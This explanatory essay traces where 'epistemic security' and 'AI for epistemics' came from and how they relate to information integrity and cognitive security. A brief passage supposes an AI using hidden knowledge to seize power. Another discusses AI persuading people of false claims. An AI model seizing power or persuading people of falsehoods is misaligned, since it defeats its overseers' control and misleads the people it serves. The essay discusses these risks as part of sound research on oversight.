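# What "AI for epistemics" and "epistemic security" mean, and where the terms came from

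## The vocabulary: epistemics, information ecosystems and the worry about AI

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which it works out what is true. A society can have more or less of this ability and can lose it, and people also use the phrase for the work of guarding it. AI for epistemics is work that makes AI systems better at finding and conveying truth, or that turns them into tools that help people reason better.

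Both terms are recent. A 2020 British report gave epistemic security its best-known definition, and posts by Lukas Finnveden and Benjamin Todd later brought AI for epistemics to a wider readership. Governments, armies and the United Nations already had their own names for the damage that bad information does, and people were using the word "epistemics" before anyone connected it with AI.

### Epistemics

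In philosophy, the adjective "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". The noun "epistemics" is common among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and among rationalists, a loose online community interested in thinking well. Academic philosophers rarely use it. *Epistemics* (Thorstad, 2023), a philosopher's critical look at effective altruism, defines the word as the movement uses it, to mean the practices that shape "knowledge, belief and opinion within a community". These include where people publish, their norms of argument, their attitude to authority and how they report uncertainty.

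Epistemology, by contrast, is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and what justifies a belief. It asks, for example, whether a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge. Someone who complains about a company's "bad epistemics" means something more practical, such as that nobody contradicts the boss or checks last year's forecasts. People usually use the word to judge such practices as good or bad, and in the hope of improving them. Thorstad's own complaints, which could all be settled without a theory of knowledge, give a fair idea of the word's range. He objects that philanthropic money influences which questions researchers take up, that much of the movement's writing skips independent review, and that a few celebrated figures get more deference than they may have earned.

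This breadth makes the word vague, and the people who use it know that. *Epistemic Progress*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, lists seven related terms, including "epistemics", "epistemology", "rationality" and "good judgment", and predicts "many conflicting and confused answers" from anyone asked to tell them apart. The common core is how a person, a group or a society forms, checks and revises its beliefs, but those are three very different scales. Software that helps one analyst make better forecasts improves epistemics, and so does a grant that keeps a local newspaper open, but there is no obvious unit for comparing them.

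### Four processes and a flood

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four processes in a society: producing information, distributing it, acquiring it and assessing it. In an invented example, heavy rain is falling in the hills above a small river town. By evening the council must decide whether to tell households on the low-lying streets to evacuate, and each household must decide whether to go.

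The first step is producing the knowledge. Gauges upstream measure the river, and forecasters use the readings to predict that water will top the flood wall at about three in the morning. This can go wrong if a gauge sticks because the council cut the maintenance budget, if the forecasters' model has no record of rain like this, or if an intruder alters the readings. The townspeople then won't learn that the water is coming, however carefully they reason, because nobody has that knowledge to give them.

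Even a good forecast still has to reach people, a step called distribution. An official may hold it back while waiting for a superior's approval, a phone mast may lose power, or a social media platform may rank the warning below livelier posts. Delay also does damage, because people keep talking in the meantime. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives a real example from the English town of Southport in 2024, where official reporting of a violent attack was slow, fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread during the delay, and riots followed.

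Acquisition is the step most easily overlooked. The summary of the 2020 report on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists only the other three. But a message can arrive on a phone without anyone taking it in. One resident has had forty notifications that day and swipes the warning away with the rest. Another gets all his news from a group chat where nobody passes on anything from the council. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* links the first failure to information abundance, which spreads people's attention thin, and also describes insular communities that reject whatever challenges their accepted views.

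The remaining step is assessment, in which people decide whether to believe the information they receive. Suppose a woman on the lowest street reads the flood warning. The council ordered an evacuation two years ago and the river stayed within its banks, and a neighbour has just forwarded a fake clip of the mayor cancelling the current warning. She may stay at home even though the warning is sound. People can also believe a rumour they should have doubted. In 2019, as Seger recounts, WhatsApp messages about the British bank Metro Bank led customers to withdraw their money although the bank was solvent. The rumour was credible because the bank's share price really had fallen. People therefore need to trust a source about as much as it deserves, since a town that believes every warning is as badly off as one that believes none.

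The four steps also interfere with one another. If the council worries that people are missing its alerts, it can send one every hour, but many residents will then start to ignore them. For this reason, Seger and colleagues warn against treating threats as separate problems, each with its own narrow fix. They also count "adversaries and blunderers" together as sources of harm. In the flood town, a hacker and a careless maintenance contractor can leave the forecasters with the same useless gauge.

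### Three older terms

"Information ecosystem" is the loosest of the competing terms and probably the most widespread. It covers the people, institutions, media and platforms that produce and spread information. The United Nations (2024) opens its *Global Principles for Information Integrity* with the term, and International IDEA's *Designing Resilience*, a discussion paper on information threats to democracy, warns that attacks will slowly degrade "the integrity of national information ecosystems". In this usage, the channels and the relations among those who depend on them are at risk. The metaphor is useful because it draws attention to slow losses. If the flood town's newspaper closed three years earlier, the closure helps explain what happened that night, even though the paper never printed a falsehood about the river.

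An ecosystem, however, has no purpose, and the metaphor gives no standard for when one is healthy. The United Nations supplies one by listing good things: full freedom of expression, accurate and reliable information, no discrimination or hate, and openness to all. These can conflict, and the metaphor doesn't help in choosing among them. It also draws attention to the surroundings of the woman on the lowest street more than to how she weighs what she reads. Writers on epistemic security still use the term. Seger, for example, describes epistemic security as the protection of "information ecosystems, supply chains, and infrastructure".

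International organisations prefer the term "information integrity", but its meaning has changed. An earlier UN policy brief focused on content, defining the term by "the accuracy, consistency, and reliability of information". Bot Populi's commentary *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, which calls the term "highly contested", reports critics' objection that this definition focuses on individual pieces of information and neglects the economic, political and social forces that shape them. The 2024 principles then adopted a far broader notion of a pluralistic information space that champions human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) similarly broadened the term, but in more careful language, defining it as "the result of an information environment" that promotes access to accurate, evidence-based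 and plural sources and lets people make informed choices.

This shift makes it harder to separate the old vocabulary from the new. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a toolkit for supporters of independent media, says that information integrity concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns the stability of the knowledge system itself. That distinction fits the older UN definition of information integrity reasonably well, but it fits the OECD's poorly, because the OECD's definition already concerns a system and the OECD's recommendations include teaching people to evaluate sources.

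A real difference remains, though, because the OECD defines "information" as content that someone processes, disseminates and brings to the attention of the public or a large group. This excludes a measurement that was never taken because a gauge was stuck, and a forecast that an official has not yet released. The policies that follow from the term deal mostly with platforms, media, public communication and manipulation, and much less with whether a society is finding things out. The OECD also insists that governments should not control the information ecosystem, and adds that they themselves undermine information integrity when they create or amplify disinformation.

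The term "cognitive security" comes from defence and information warfare, and refers to protecting people's minds, whereas ordinary cybersecurity protects machines. Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, explained the idea to senators in testimony that appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426* (2017). In a classical denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. Waltzman contrasted this with a protest that Russian opposition groups planned in December 2011, using a Twitter hashtag to share instructions. Pro-government forces automatically posted rubbish under the same hashtag at ten tweets per second. Twitter's servers kept running, and the company did not intervene because the posts broke none of its rules, but the protesters could not find their instructions. In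 the terms of the flood example, this was a failure of acquisition rather than distribution.

Waltzman also quoted his own 2015 proposal for a research centre, which distinguishes cognitive security from computer security in two ways. Computer security deals with the deception of a few individuals, such as an employee who gives away a password, while cognitive security deals with the biases of large groups. In computer security, deception is a means of getting into a system, whereas in cognitive security, influence over people is the goal.

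The military vocabulary around the term remains unsettled. *Emerging Cognitive Threats* (Waltzman, 2025) uses "cognitive warfare" to mean activities that influence, protect or disrupt individual and group cognition to gain an advantage. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) still finds the concept "inconsistently defined". The US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of War to define it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026). The language has also begun to appear in civilian work on AI. *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats the information environment as a "cognitive security domain" when it discusses how people reason with chatbots.

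Cognitive security assumes an adversary, so it largely leaves out problems that don't involve one, such as a stuck gauge, a slow official or an honest mistake. It also does not necessarily help people learn the truth. Waltzman gave the U.S. Senate subcommittee six steps by which an operator can replace one narrative in a community with another, none of which depends on whether either narrative is true, and added that defenders can use the same technologies to detect such campaigns. A ministry that suppressed posts about a cracked dam, on the grounds that a hostile state was spreading them, could report a success for cognitive security even though the people below the dam knew less than before. Cases like this support the argument in Buzzell (2023), a doctoral dissertation on the ethics of cognitive security, that it is an exercise of state power that needs ethical as well as epistemic assessment.

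### Why AI strategists took up the subject

AI strategists, the researchers who study how powerful AI might arrive and what governments and laboratories should do about it, came to the subject partly through security. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) sorted the threats from hostile uses of AI into digital, physical and political security. The political threats came from using AI to automate surveillance, persuasion and deception. They expected fake video of politicians, propaganda tailored to each recipient's personality, and bots that pass for citizens with opinions. They judged that the technology for recording and authenticating video was still ahead of forgery, but that this might not last, and that good forgeries would also help people deny true accusations. They also drew on work on information warfare, quoting Waltzman's remark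 that the internet has "democratized" the ability to influence.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately limited their study to cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another's security. They considered indirect and system-wide effects important but left them out. "Political security" in this sense therefore has the same gap as cognitive security. Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the co-authors, later co-wrote the 2020 report on epistemic security, which covers blunderers as well as adversaries.

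AI deserves special attention here because printing presses and social networks spread claims that people have made, whereas a language model composes claims and can deliver them to millions of people at once, in a different form for each. Developers are also building AI tutors, AI peer reviewers and AI systems that carry out scientific research, so AI has a growing influence on what counts as known. In the flood town, a single AI system might one day produce the forecast, write the alert and answer the woman who asks at midnight whether she really has to leave. If that system is wrong about the river, the forecast, the alert and the answer will all be wrong, and she will have no chance to notice two sources disagreeing. If it is right, it can explain the forecast in her own language and tell her why this warning differs from the false alarm two years ago. Because AI could either mislead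 people or help them understand, some people in the field build reasoning tools while others work on "truthful AI", meaning systems that avoid stating falsehoods.

Strategists also worry about how decisions about AI itself will be made. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, count "epistemic erosion" among the systemic risks, the kind that no single actor intends. They argue that personalised disinformation and persuasive AI could drive people into closed ideological camps, and that this would also weaken humanity's ability to discuss how to reduce the existential risks from AI. Like the town council, a government deciding whether to restrict a new system depends on somebody having produced the evidence, on the evidence having reached the ministers, and on the ministers being able to tell good evidence from bad.

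In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) bases this argument on a rising threshold, meaning that a society needs more and more epistemic security to prepare for the risks it faces. The argument does not require a decline in public reasoning, which would be hard to prove. Similarly, a town that builds new streets on a flood plain needs better flood warnings even if its gauges work as well as before.

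## Epistemic security: protecting how a society comes to know things

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), probably coined the term "epistemic security". The main evidence is a September 2020 footnote in *AI Governance*, political scientist Allan Dafoe's essay on how researchers could help the world manage advanced AI. Dafoe headed one short passage "Epistemic Security" and wrote in a note to the heading, "I believe Shahar Avin coined this term." He had reason to know, since he led the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Avin's colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh commented under the essay that the Cambridge researchers had discussed these ideas with that centre. But Dafoe did not sound certain, and he cited no document.

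Earlier records also support this. Avin still used the term "political security" in *Near term AI security risks*, a talk he gave shortly before Brundage and colleagues published their 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. By November 2018 he was leading "Epistemic Security Workshops". CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists them as part of a series with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how machine learning might change propaganda. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned that Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology and AI, attended some of the earlier workshops.

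So Avin was using the term almost two years before the footnote, though somebody else in the room may have said it first. Philosophers had long called a belief epistemically secure when its grounds are firm, but Avin may have been the first to apply the words to a whole society.

Dafoe did not define the term. The passage is part of a list of ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without a superintelligent machine seizing power. He wrote that social media has arguably left political communities more polarised and with fewer agreed facts, and that hostile states exploit this. Democracies that deliberate badly are less likely to handle the development of advanced AI well. Bad deliberation would be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an existential risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Dafoe compared work on such factors to anti-smoking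 policy, which can do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy.

### The 2020 report

A month later, Elizabeth Seger, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published the definition that most later writers start from. They worked with the Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence. According to *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a society is epistemically secure if it "reliably averts threats" to the processes that people use to produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information.

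The word "reliably" in this definition makes security an ability, so a society isn't necessarily secure just because nobody has yet tried to mislead it. And because the definition is about averting threats, it sets no standard for how much a society should know. A country with a handful of scientists and one small newspaper could count as secure if it protected them well.

The method came from security planning. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes how the organisers and their guests worked through six invented crises: a global health emergency, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they mapped adversaries in red, the groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, and the public and other affected groups in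 green. They then looked for weak points in the red and blue networks and used yellow to mark where someone could intervene. They also practised red-teaming, which means planning an attack from the adversary's side to find holes in one's own defences.

The same four weaknesses kept turning up: new technology makes interference easier, attention is scarce, insular groups form quickly and last, and people find it harder to judge a source when a recommendation algorithm selects what they see or a language system writes it. Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), later explained why this last weakness is so easy to exploit. People in a hurry rely on shortcuts, such as asking whether many others, or their friends, believe a claim. Those shortcuts usually work, but a few thousand automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular. Fakes also make people doubt genuine evidence. Seger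 mentions a Malaysian cabinet minister who was cleared partly because of an allegation of fakery, and a coup in Gabon whose leaders justified it with a similar allegation.

Seger and her co-authors made seven recommendations, mostly for further research and capacity. They wanted governments to deter people from spreading falsehoods, help people recognise trustworthy sources, "signal boost" reliable information that bears on decisions, and watch for hostile activity during a crisis. The rest were to map the whole system, train experts and keep in touch with them. CSER illustrated some of the recommendations with policies, including penalties for knowingly spreading false information, fines for news organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for "epistemically responsible" sources. CSER thought the whole package was unlikely to solve a flood of misinformation like the one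 around COVID-19.

The pandemic made the workshops look prescient. The newsletter *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) notes that one scenario, from 2018, featured a pandemic with speculation about its origin, widespread disinformation and extra strain on health services. Seger also describes the approach as having been predictive. This is some evidence that the method finds real weak points, but not much, because researchers at a centre for catastrophic risk would have put a pandemic on almost any list of six crises, and epidemics have always prompted rumours about their source.

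### The rising threshold

None of this establishes that epistemic security deserves priority over other work on catastrophic risk. The case for that rests on Seger's 2023 argument from a rising threshold, which does not depend on any decline in public reasoning. Spelled out, with the steps the conclusion requires, it goes like this:

1. To prepare for and respond to the crises it faces, a society needs some minimum level of epistemic security.
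2. That minimum is rising.
3. The society's actual level is not rising as fast.
4. So the actual level will at some point be too low, even if it never falls.
5. A shortfall would weaken the response to many catastrophic risks at once, and people can do something about it, so it should be a priority.

For illustration, suppose epistemic security could be scored from 0 to 100, and that a society's actual score rises by 0.1 a year while the score it needs rises by 0.75.

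| Year (invented) | Actual level | Level needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 20 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 40 | 64 | 75 | −11 |

The lines cross after about 23 years, and from then on the society is in trouble even though its institutions have improved every year. A society can also get worse and still be adequate, for example if it slips from 60 to 50 but needs only 45. Arguments about whether people were better informed in 1990 are therefore less conclusive than they seem, because they leave out what people needed to know.

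The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on its premises, and the idea of a single minimum is doubtful. Deflecting an asteroid, one of Seger's examples of what new knowledge makes possible, depends mainly on astronomers, engineers and a few governments. In a pandemic, millions of people have to decide whom to believe about face coverings and treatments. A society could be well prepared to deflect an asteroid and still respond badly to a pandemic. A response also doesn't have to fail at a particular threshold. If 70 per cent of households in the flood town leave instead of 80 per cent, more people are in danger, but the evacuation doesn't suddenly stop working at some percentage. A weaker version of the argument survives this objection, in which crises become steadily more harmful as the gap grows.

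The best reason to think the requirement is rising is that alarming news now reaches people within seconds and they have to judge it within minutes, which their grandparents rarely had to do. Seger describes an unplanned panic at London's Oxford Circus in 2017, when the official terrorist threat level was "severe". Two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Technologies that could do more damage also leave less room for a slow or confused response.

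But a society can also lower the requirement. When a government guarantees bank deposits, customers who believe a false rumour have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. A higher flood wall makes it less important that everyone reads the flood warning. Societies therefore have some choice over how far the threshold rises, and some of the best responses may not involve information.

The claim that actual security lags behind is the hardest to check. Seger herself wrote in 2022 that the world is in one respect "more epistemically secure than ever before", since science produces more knowledge and networks carry it faster. She thought people struggle with assessment, the last of the four processes. If production improves while assessment gets worse, whether overall security is rising depends on how much weight each is given.

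There is also no agreed way to measure epistemic security. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) says researchers still have to develop operational measures. Its candidates include the share of widely seen media that carries a verifiable record of its origin, how far controlled exposure to synthetic content shifts what people believe or do, the effort it takes to authenticate a claim, and "correction latency", the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic. Correction latency looks the most useful for testing Seger's argument, because it allows a direct comparison between how fast a society reaches agreement and how fast it needs to. To use invented figures, if a rumour can empty a bank in six hours and people take nine to accept the correction, that society is three hours too slow for that kind of crisis. Measurements like this, repeated over some years and for several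 kinds of crisis, could show whether the gap is widening, but until someone makes them, the lag remains a reasonable guess.

The claim that a shortfall in epistemic security makes it a priority also needs support. The need for competent officials, spare hospital beds and trust between governments may be rising for the same reasons, so a rising threshold does not by itself put epistemic security ahead of them. Seger partly answers this by pointing out that crisis management includes scanning for dangers before they arrive. A government that cannot tell real threats from invented ones will not know where it needs the hospital beds. Epistemic security therefore helps with an unusually wide range of crises, but it remains unclear whether spending an extra million pounds on it would improve it much.

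### Supply chains and crisis plans

Seger later moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, and brought the term into British politics. Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) describes the goal for Britain as "healthy and robust information supply chains" that can withstand harmful interference.

Sources give different dates for this work. A parliamentary question cites a Demos report published on 29 November 2024, with a subtitle about protecting the supply chain and "strengthening democratic discourse for the next political era". A library catalogue lists 27 February 2025 as the posting date of the discussion paper subtitled "Fortifying the UK's information supply chain to tackle the democratic emergency". The different subtitles suggest that Demos issued two texts under one main title. The February date applies to the discussion paper and its recommendations.

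The supply-chain image shifts the emphasis by treating information as something like food or electricity, which other people make and deliver and a government has a duty to keep flowing. Demos named four weak points in Britain: the mass digitisation of communication, weakened news organisations, a heightened risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. It asked the British government for a fresh analysis of threats, clearer responsibility within Whitehall, new regulation, support for domestic media, and better protection for elections and candidates. Demos focused more than the 2020 report on British institutions and elections, and less on how people decide what to believe.

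In May 2025 a parliamentarian asked the Home Office whether the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce had assessed what the Demos report meant for its policies. According to Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025), the minister Dan Jarvis replied on 5 June that the science and technology department was working to "build information resilience", partly through the Online Safety Act, and that officials had contacted Demos to learn more. He did not say that anyone had made an assessment, and he did not use the term "epistemic security".

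Later that year, Demos launched a policy platform called the Epistemic Security Network. Tech Policy Press' profile of Hannah Perry, who led the launch, describes it as a home for collective efforts to protect democracy. In October, Demos published *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a guest report by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin. They define epistemic security as a society's collective ability "to keep its knowledge safe" and use the concept to diagnose the health of a democracy. The Council of Australasian Museum Directors summarises their scheme as one in which democracies hollow out and finally become simulations when people can no longer see and trust verification, deliberation and accountability. That claim goes much further than the 2020 definition, which concerned whether a society could get reliable information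 in time to act.

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* returned to crisis planning in January 2026. Seger wrote it with five colleagues at Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Turing Institute. It defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information", which no longer mentions threats. A country that doubles its output of good research becomes more secure under this definition even if its defences stay the same, which was not true under the 2020 definition. The poorly informed but well-guarded country described earlier no longer counts as secure.

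For this report, 30 experts from industry, universities and government met in September 2025 and developed four scenarios. Seger describes the financial one in most detail:

- Hostile states spend a long time wearing down confidence in British banks, with exaggerated stories that have some basis in fact.
- Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, and propagandists present the thefts as proof of a cover-up, so official reassurance stops working.
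- Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and banking systems buckle under the rush of withdrawals.
- One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, which people take as confirmation that everything is collapsing.

In the other scenarios, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack, courts cannot rely on evidence because digital records have been corrupted, and a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

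To support the bank story, Seger cites the Metro Bank rumour, a survey in which 43 per cent of Britons thought the government trustworthy, and a person who put £76,000 into a non-existent fund after scammers faked videos of the consumer champion Martin Lewis. These precedents show that each step could happen, but they are much weaker evidence about the whole sequence. If five steps were independent and each had an even chance, all five would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether the real chances are higher or lower, or how much one step makes the next more likely. Seger says the crisis has not happened because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned", but the same could be said of any disaster that has not occurred.

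The exercise is more useful for choosing precautions. The experts identified seven areas for action that recurred in all four scenarios: local and regional news, media literacy, records of where content came from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis procedures for online platforms, and government preparedness. The recurrence is limited evidence for these priorities, since the same people designed all four scenarios around failures of information. But most of the measures would be of some use in an ordinary flood or power cut, even if the bank run never happens.

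### Who guards the knowledge?

The word "security" carries a risk. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that unusual powers and secrecy start to seem reasonable. This could be dangerous when applied to knowledge, because someone has to decide which information is reliable before anyone can protect it. If the state provides the protection, it will probably make that decision, and governments have their own reasons to hide things.

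This worry is plausible. CSER addressed the 2020 recommendations to governments "or other guardians" of reliable information, and its examples included fines and certificates. *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes its case by pointing out that Russia and China treat the cognitive domain as a battlefield. Perry, in an article addressed to a new British prime minister, warns that epistemic security is at risk and says the next government "needs to take back control". She is arguing for a more resilient information ecosystem, but a reader who already distrusts the government could easily take this as a call for state control of information.

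Nina Jankowicz faced that reaction in 2022, when the Biden administration appointed her to lead a Disinformation Governance Board inside the Department of Homeland Security. In written evidence to the British Parliament, she said that politicians and partisan media were calling it a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its launch, after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. She describes the board as a harmless coordinating body charged with protecting privacy and civil liberties, and says the accusation that she would censor Americans was baseless. She also concedes that it was "poorly-named". Even if she is right about its purpose, a board meant to strengthen trust lost a good deal of it on the first day, partly because of its name.

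Advocates of epistemic security know about the problem. Seger discussed possible negative consequences of the "securitization of knowledge" on the *Futurized* podcast in 2024. Their best reply is the 2020 definition, which protects processes, not a list of approved truths. By that definition, a minister who suppresses an inconvenient forecast is himself an epistemic threat. CSER made a similar point about COVID-19 when it blamed the loss of trust in health authorities on "the muzzling of important information sources" as well as misinformation. It also wanted anyone promoting reliable information to engage with different communities' views of what makes information true and useful.

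This reply works for some policies and fails for others. A digital signature that shows where a video came from lets citizens check the government's videos and everyone else's, and nobody has to rule on whether the contents are true. Funding local newspapers is a harder case, because officials who choose which papers to fund can punish critical ones, though an independent body could choose instead. Penalties for knowingly spreading falsehoods require an official ruling on what is false. Courts already make such rulings in fraud and libel cases, with evidence and a right of appeal, but extending them to political claims during a crisis would be far riskier, because the facts are least settled then and the government has the most to lose. Certifying news sources has a milder form of the same weakness. CSER's proposed standard is whether a publisher has done all it practicably can to spread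 well-founded information, and whoever applies that standard can use it to pressure the publisher.

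## AI for epistemics: using AI to improve reasoning

The phrase "AI for epistemics" came into use in 2024, mainly through posts by Lukas Finnveden in January and August and by Benjamin Todd in May. Both credit Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term consequences of AI, with much of the thinking behind their posts.

Finnveden's *Project ideas* was a series of lists for people who expected AI to transform the world within about ten years, and the January post covered epistemics. Finnveden hoped that developers could make an AI's honesty more certain than any person's, and that cheap AI labour would allow far more thorough investigations. Developers can also control what information an AI receives, so they can test it on questions whose answers it hasn't been given. But he feared that AI would become better than any human at persuasion, that people would ask their AI assistants to shield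 them from views they dislike, and that people who delegate their decisions to AI could let their own beliefs become less accurate without losing any influence.

He thought the work should start early, partly because an organisation needs years to earn a reputation. People may also accept a method more readily before they know which side of their disputes it will favour. One of his proposals was a non-partisan government agency, similar to the US Congressional Budget Office, that would use AI to advise on policy.

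That post has a section headed "Why AI matters for epistemics", but Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, may have been the first to use "AI for epistemics" as a name. Todd (2024), in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, described an idea he had come across on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, and thanked Shulman, "who first suggested it". Todd's post appeared on his own site on 19 May and the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it was titled "Project idea: AI for epistemics".

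Todd expected governments and AI companies to have little time to make very hard judgements, such as how likely a new system is to pursue goals its makers did not intend. A start-up could sell AI forecasting tools to financial firms and offer political leaders a free version, so that the leaders would already be using it when a big decision about AI came up. The tools would improve whenever the underlying models did.

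Some people were doing this kind of work before it had a name. Todd listed five existing projects, including Ought and Elicit. Ought was a non-profit lab that studied how machine learning could support careful reasoning, and Elicit is the research assistant that grew out of it. In January, Finnveden had also cited Ought as an example of building tools for researchers.

### Better answers and deserved trust

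Finnveden's longer essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), is published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Finnveden, who again says he owes a lot to Shulman, divides the work into two categories. The first is improving AI systems' epistemic capabilities, meaning their ability to find things out and make predictions, if possible faster than their other capabilities. The second is helping AI's findings spread and earn as much trust as they deserve. He wrote far more about capabilities, but said this was an accident of how the essay came about and that he did not think trust mattered less.

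Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a flood forecast can be correct but protect nobody because the council does not believe it.

Finnveden sets different standards for AI as a producer of knowledge and AI as a communicator. For the producer, which does original research, he wants openness about how it reached its results, very little censorship of them, and many institutions with differing politics that can check the methods. Rival parties might train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers converge.

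For AIs that communicate knowledge by talking with people and answering their questions, he wants companies to publish the rules their models follow, and independent evaluators to check whether a model contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. Evaluators could also test whether people get more questions about a topic wrong after discussing related matters with the model, which would suggest that it is misleading them. He would consider banning payments to make someone else's AI speak well of you. He is more cautious about laws against AI falsehoods because they could be used to push political agendas, a problem that penalties for human misinformation also have.

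### Three comparisons

A more capable AI does not necessarily improve public reasoning, so Finnveden compares each capability he wants with one that could do harm. His first comparison, which he calls "asymmetric persuasion", is between how good an AI is at persuading people of true things and how good it is at persuading them of anything. As an example with invented figures, suppose two systems argue for a set of claims, half of them true, to people who have no opinion yet.

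| Invented test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with true claims | 60% | 55% |
| Success with false claims | 50% | 15% |
| Success with any claim | 55% | 35% |
| True claims compared with any claim | 1.09 | 1.57 |
| Chance that a claim is true, once someone accepts it | 55% | 79% |

System A convinces more people than System B, even when its claims are true. But its success is little evidence that a claim is true, because the people it convinces are right only slightly more than half the time. The people System B convinces are right about four times in five. That accuracy depends on what the owner uses the system for. If nine in ten of the claims were false, the people System B convinced would be right only about 29 per cent of the time. Asymmetric persuasion makes lying less rewarding, but it does not remove the need for rules about how AI communicates.

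The second comparison is between understanding the world and building new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, biological research and robotics. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it is good for understanding to advance faster, because new technologies can cause accidents or reach the wrong people. He thinks it may be possible to speed up one without the other, since work on technology usually has quicker feedback, more exact mathematics, more self-contained problems and less politics.

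The same differences suggest that building will advance faster by default. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to how easily developers can tell whether code works. Nobody can test a foreign policy by running many versions of it to see which ones fail.

Finally, Finnveden compares the knowledge that developers can extract from an AI for their own goals with the knowledge the AI could use for its own. An AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful hypotheses about the economy, but its developers would see only projected prices. An AI that can use knowledge its developers can't access would have an advantage if it ever tried to seize power. Even an AI with no such ambition would be more useful for goals that are easy to measure, like making a sale, than for goals like giving sound advice.

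To narrow this gap, he recommends research on "scalable oversight", in which people use AI to help supervise AI more capable than themselves, and on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer directly. Both are already part of AI safety research. They also partly address Todd's worry that projects in this area might speed up AI in general. Drawing out what a model already knows seems less risky than building a new, more powerful model for forecasting, though Finnveden concedes that it could speed up AI research too.

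### Would it happen anyway?

Finnveden expects many improvements to become irrelevant within a couple of years, for two reasons. First, methods built on human expertise tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power, which AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Second, AI companies will do some of the work better because they have large incentives to do it. So before starting a project, it makes sense to ask whether more computing power or commercial demand would solve the problem anyway.

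Using AI to generate forecasting questions passes this test, in his view. One AI writes questions about tomorrow's news, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the next day's paper and scores the forecasts. More computing power makes this project more valuable because it yields more questions for training and testing. Teaching AI agents to carry out long tasks and use software designed for humans fails the test. It would make AI forecasters much better, but the industry is already spending heavily on it, so a small non-profit would add almost nothing.

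By 2026 Forethought thought there was probably already appetite to invest in forecasting, which weakens the case for charitable funding. The case for funding experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth may hold up better. Researchers can train an AI only on old data and test it on later events, but they can't test people this way because people already know what happened. If researchers want a long record of how people forecast with AI advice, they have to start collecting it now.

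Finnveden also values projects that will not last, if they show AI companies and governments what is coming. He is unsure that demonstrations would persuade anyone, and notes that human forecasting has never been widely adopted. He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily because people in the field already measure AI performance in numbers.

### Hackathons, fellowships and prizes

The field was tiny in early 2025, when the funding platform Manifund and Elicit hosted a hackathon in San Francisco. About 40 people took part, and Manifund's Austin Chen told them that everyone who cared about the subject might be in the room, apart from a few who had joined remotely. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* lists nine projects, each built in about eight hours, and three winners who split $10,000.

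The organisers defined AI for epistemics broadly to include tools for individuals, for society as a whole, and for use inside AI systems. A planning document, *Hackathon categories*, suggested an "honest friend" that criticises a draft frankly but kindly, and a tool that measures imprecision in "microlies". A blatant falsehood counts as one lie, and a slight inaccuracy counts as a small fraction of one.

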